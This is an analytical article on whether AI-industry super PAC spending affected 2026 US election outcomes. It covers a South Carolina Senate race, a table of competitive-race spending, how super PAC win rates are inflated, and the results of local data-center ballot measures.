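Experiments suggest that advertising changes few votes in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments and found an average effect on vote choice of zero. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls or mail, so the result is less certain for television. Contact long before an election persuaded some people, but the effect faded before they voted.

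Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters cannot simply choose their own party. That supports the AI networks' decision to spend most of their money there. Kalla and Broockman also found an exception: a campaign can persuade people when its opponent holds an unusually unpopular position and the campaign works hard to find the voters who care about it. This could have helped Andrews, since support for data centers may have been such a position.

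Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. Seeing one raised support for the candidate it favored by an average of about 0.7 percentage points. Applying that to every voter in South Carolina gives:

2,000,000 × 0.7% = 14,000 votes

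Even if all 14,000 had come from Andrews, they would have been less than a third of the 44,000 that Graham needed. The estimate is generous because it assumes that everyone saw an advertisement and that its effect lasted until they voted. But it may be too low because Graham was much less well known than a presidential candidate. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, found that television advertising has larger effects in races below the presidential level.

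So $4.8 million could plausibly have moved the result by a fraction of a point, or perhaps a full point. That might have saved Graham if the race had been as close as the late polls suggested, but she lost by 4.4 points. Andrews's winning margin was also close to the 3-point lead in her campaign's poll of 5 October, before most of the pro-AI money arrived.

Polls showed a brief recovery for Graham in late October. Building the Future's advertisements began on 17 October, and Trump held a rally for her in Pendleton on 21 October. Gioino reported that a Citadel poll found her support 7 points higher among people interviewed after the rally than among those interviewed before it. The advertisements may have contributed, but they started four days before the rally, so Trump's visit is a more likely cause of a sudden change.

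The money may even have hurt Graham. It let Andrews attack the amount and the rich donors behind it, and the advertisements it paid for were about Graham's work with blind residents and did not address that attack.

### The two networks in competitive races

The AI industry spent more on Graham's race than on any other competitive general election race. The table lists the main competitive races in which either network spent money, with results and amounts from Sataua and White. Some of the money was spent during the primaries.

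| Race | Network | Candidate | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and Building the Future | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.80 million | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $259,574 | Won |
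| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,426 | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,485 | Won |

The pro-AI side spent $6.2 million in these races, and only 4% of it supported a winner. Public First spent $2.7 million, about a third of it on the winning side. Its record looks better mainly because it attacked a Republican incumbent in Colorado in a year when many Republican incumbents lost.

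Party explains these results better than AI policy does. Five of the six Republicans the networks supported lost, and the only Democrat they supported won. In Florida, where the networks backed opposing candidates, the pro-AI network's candidate won because the network had chosen the Democrat.

Some Republicans backed by other AI groups also lost. Alliance for a Better Future, which White describes as a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers in Michigan and $810,000 for Susan Collins in Maine. It also supported Ashley Hinson in Iowa. All three Senate candidates lost.

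Jon Husted, the main target of the AI-skeptic groups, lost to Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The Republican Senate committee had warned AI companies about this outcome.

Each network spent more on the New York primary that Alex Bores lost than on any other race that year. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing him. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, although the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted.

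### Why a super PAC can lose and still report a high win rate

A super PAC's win rate depends mostly on which races it enters. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White separated the races by how competitive they were. Her count covered 92 races and found 84 wins:

| Type of race | Wins | Races | Win rate |
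|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake could have lost every competitive race and still won 80% overall:

74 ÷ 92 = 80%

A group can raise its win rate further by giving small sums to more safe candidates, but those sums have less effect on the share of its money that backed winners. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

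The AI networks' spending can be scored the same way. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report cited by Stan. Representative Ritchie Torres, one of the Democrats it had supported most, was certain to win his New York district in November, and his victory would count as much in a win rate as Graham's defeat.

Backing safe candidates can still gain the industry allies in Congress, but a high win rate among such candidates is not evidence that the money got them elected.

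In *Election results*, White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it Toss-up or Lean. Graham's seat moved to Lean only on 20 October, so White's results, like Sledge's 5% figure, depend on the date of the ratings.

Dollar totals that combine the AI and cryptocurrency industries are a poor guide to how the AI groups did, because they include about $64 million that cryptocurrency groups spent on the losing side in Ohio. In the 12 competitive races that news organizations had called by the morning after the election, the two industries' super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, and their candidates had lost nine. Without Ohio, they had spent more on the winning side than on the losing side, although their candidates still lost eight of the other 11 races.

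### The ballot measures on data centers

Voters also went against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November, Stan reported. These results are much better evidence of what people thought about data centers than any candidate's defeat, because the measures were about the projects and had no party labels.

The 41 places were probably not typical, because opponents are most likely to get a measure on the ballot where a project has already angered people. The results therefore don't mean that 40 of any 41 communities would vote the same way. But they fit the national polls, in which between 61% and 71% opposed a data center nearby.

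The measures also do not show that data centers changed votes for Congress. A Republican could vote against a local project and for a Republican senator on the same ballot. In places with a measure, voters may have felt less need to punish a candidate because they could stop the project themselves.

### How the two sides and outside observers read the results

The pro-AI groups lost their most expensive general election race, and the ballot measures went badly for the industry. Public First, their rival, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama also lost, and by the same reasoning those defeats would be a blow to AI safety.

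The claim is more convincing as a prediction about Congress. Democrats are generally less friendly to data centers than Republicans, so a Congress with more Democrats is likely to be harder for the industry to persuade, even if AI didn't affect how anyone voted.

In October, before Graham lost, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

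Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) was more cautious, judging that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. The South Carolina results support this. Graham was unusually vulnerable on data centers, and her opponent attacked her over them for weeks, but other causes are enough to explain her defeat.

The loss may still weaken the network's influence over politicians. White argued that Fairshake's power came largely from lawmakers' fear of it, and that its defeats had reduced that fear. Leading the Future had tried to create the same fear by attacking Bores. Graham's defeat showed that the network's support could not protect an ally in trouble, but not that its attacks were harmless, since it had attacked nobody in the general election.

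### The money left over

Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million, WIRED reported, down from the $34 million its network had reported shortly before the vote. A super PAC can keep unspent money for later elections, so the network could begin the 2028 campaign with more than four times what pro-AI groups spent on Graham. Its donors could also quickly replace what it had spent, since the Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman gifts alone totaled $75 million.
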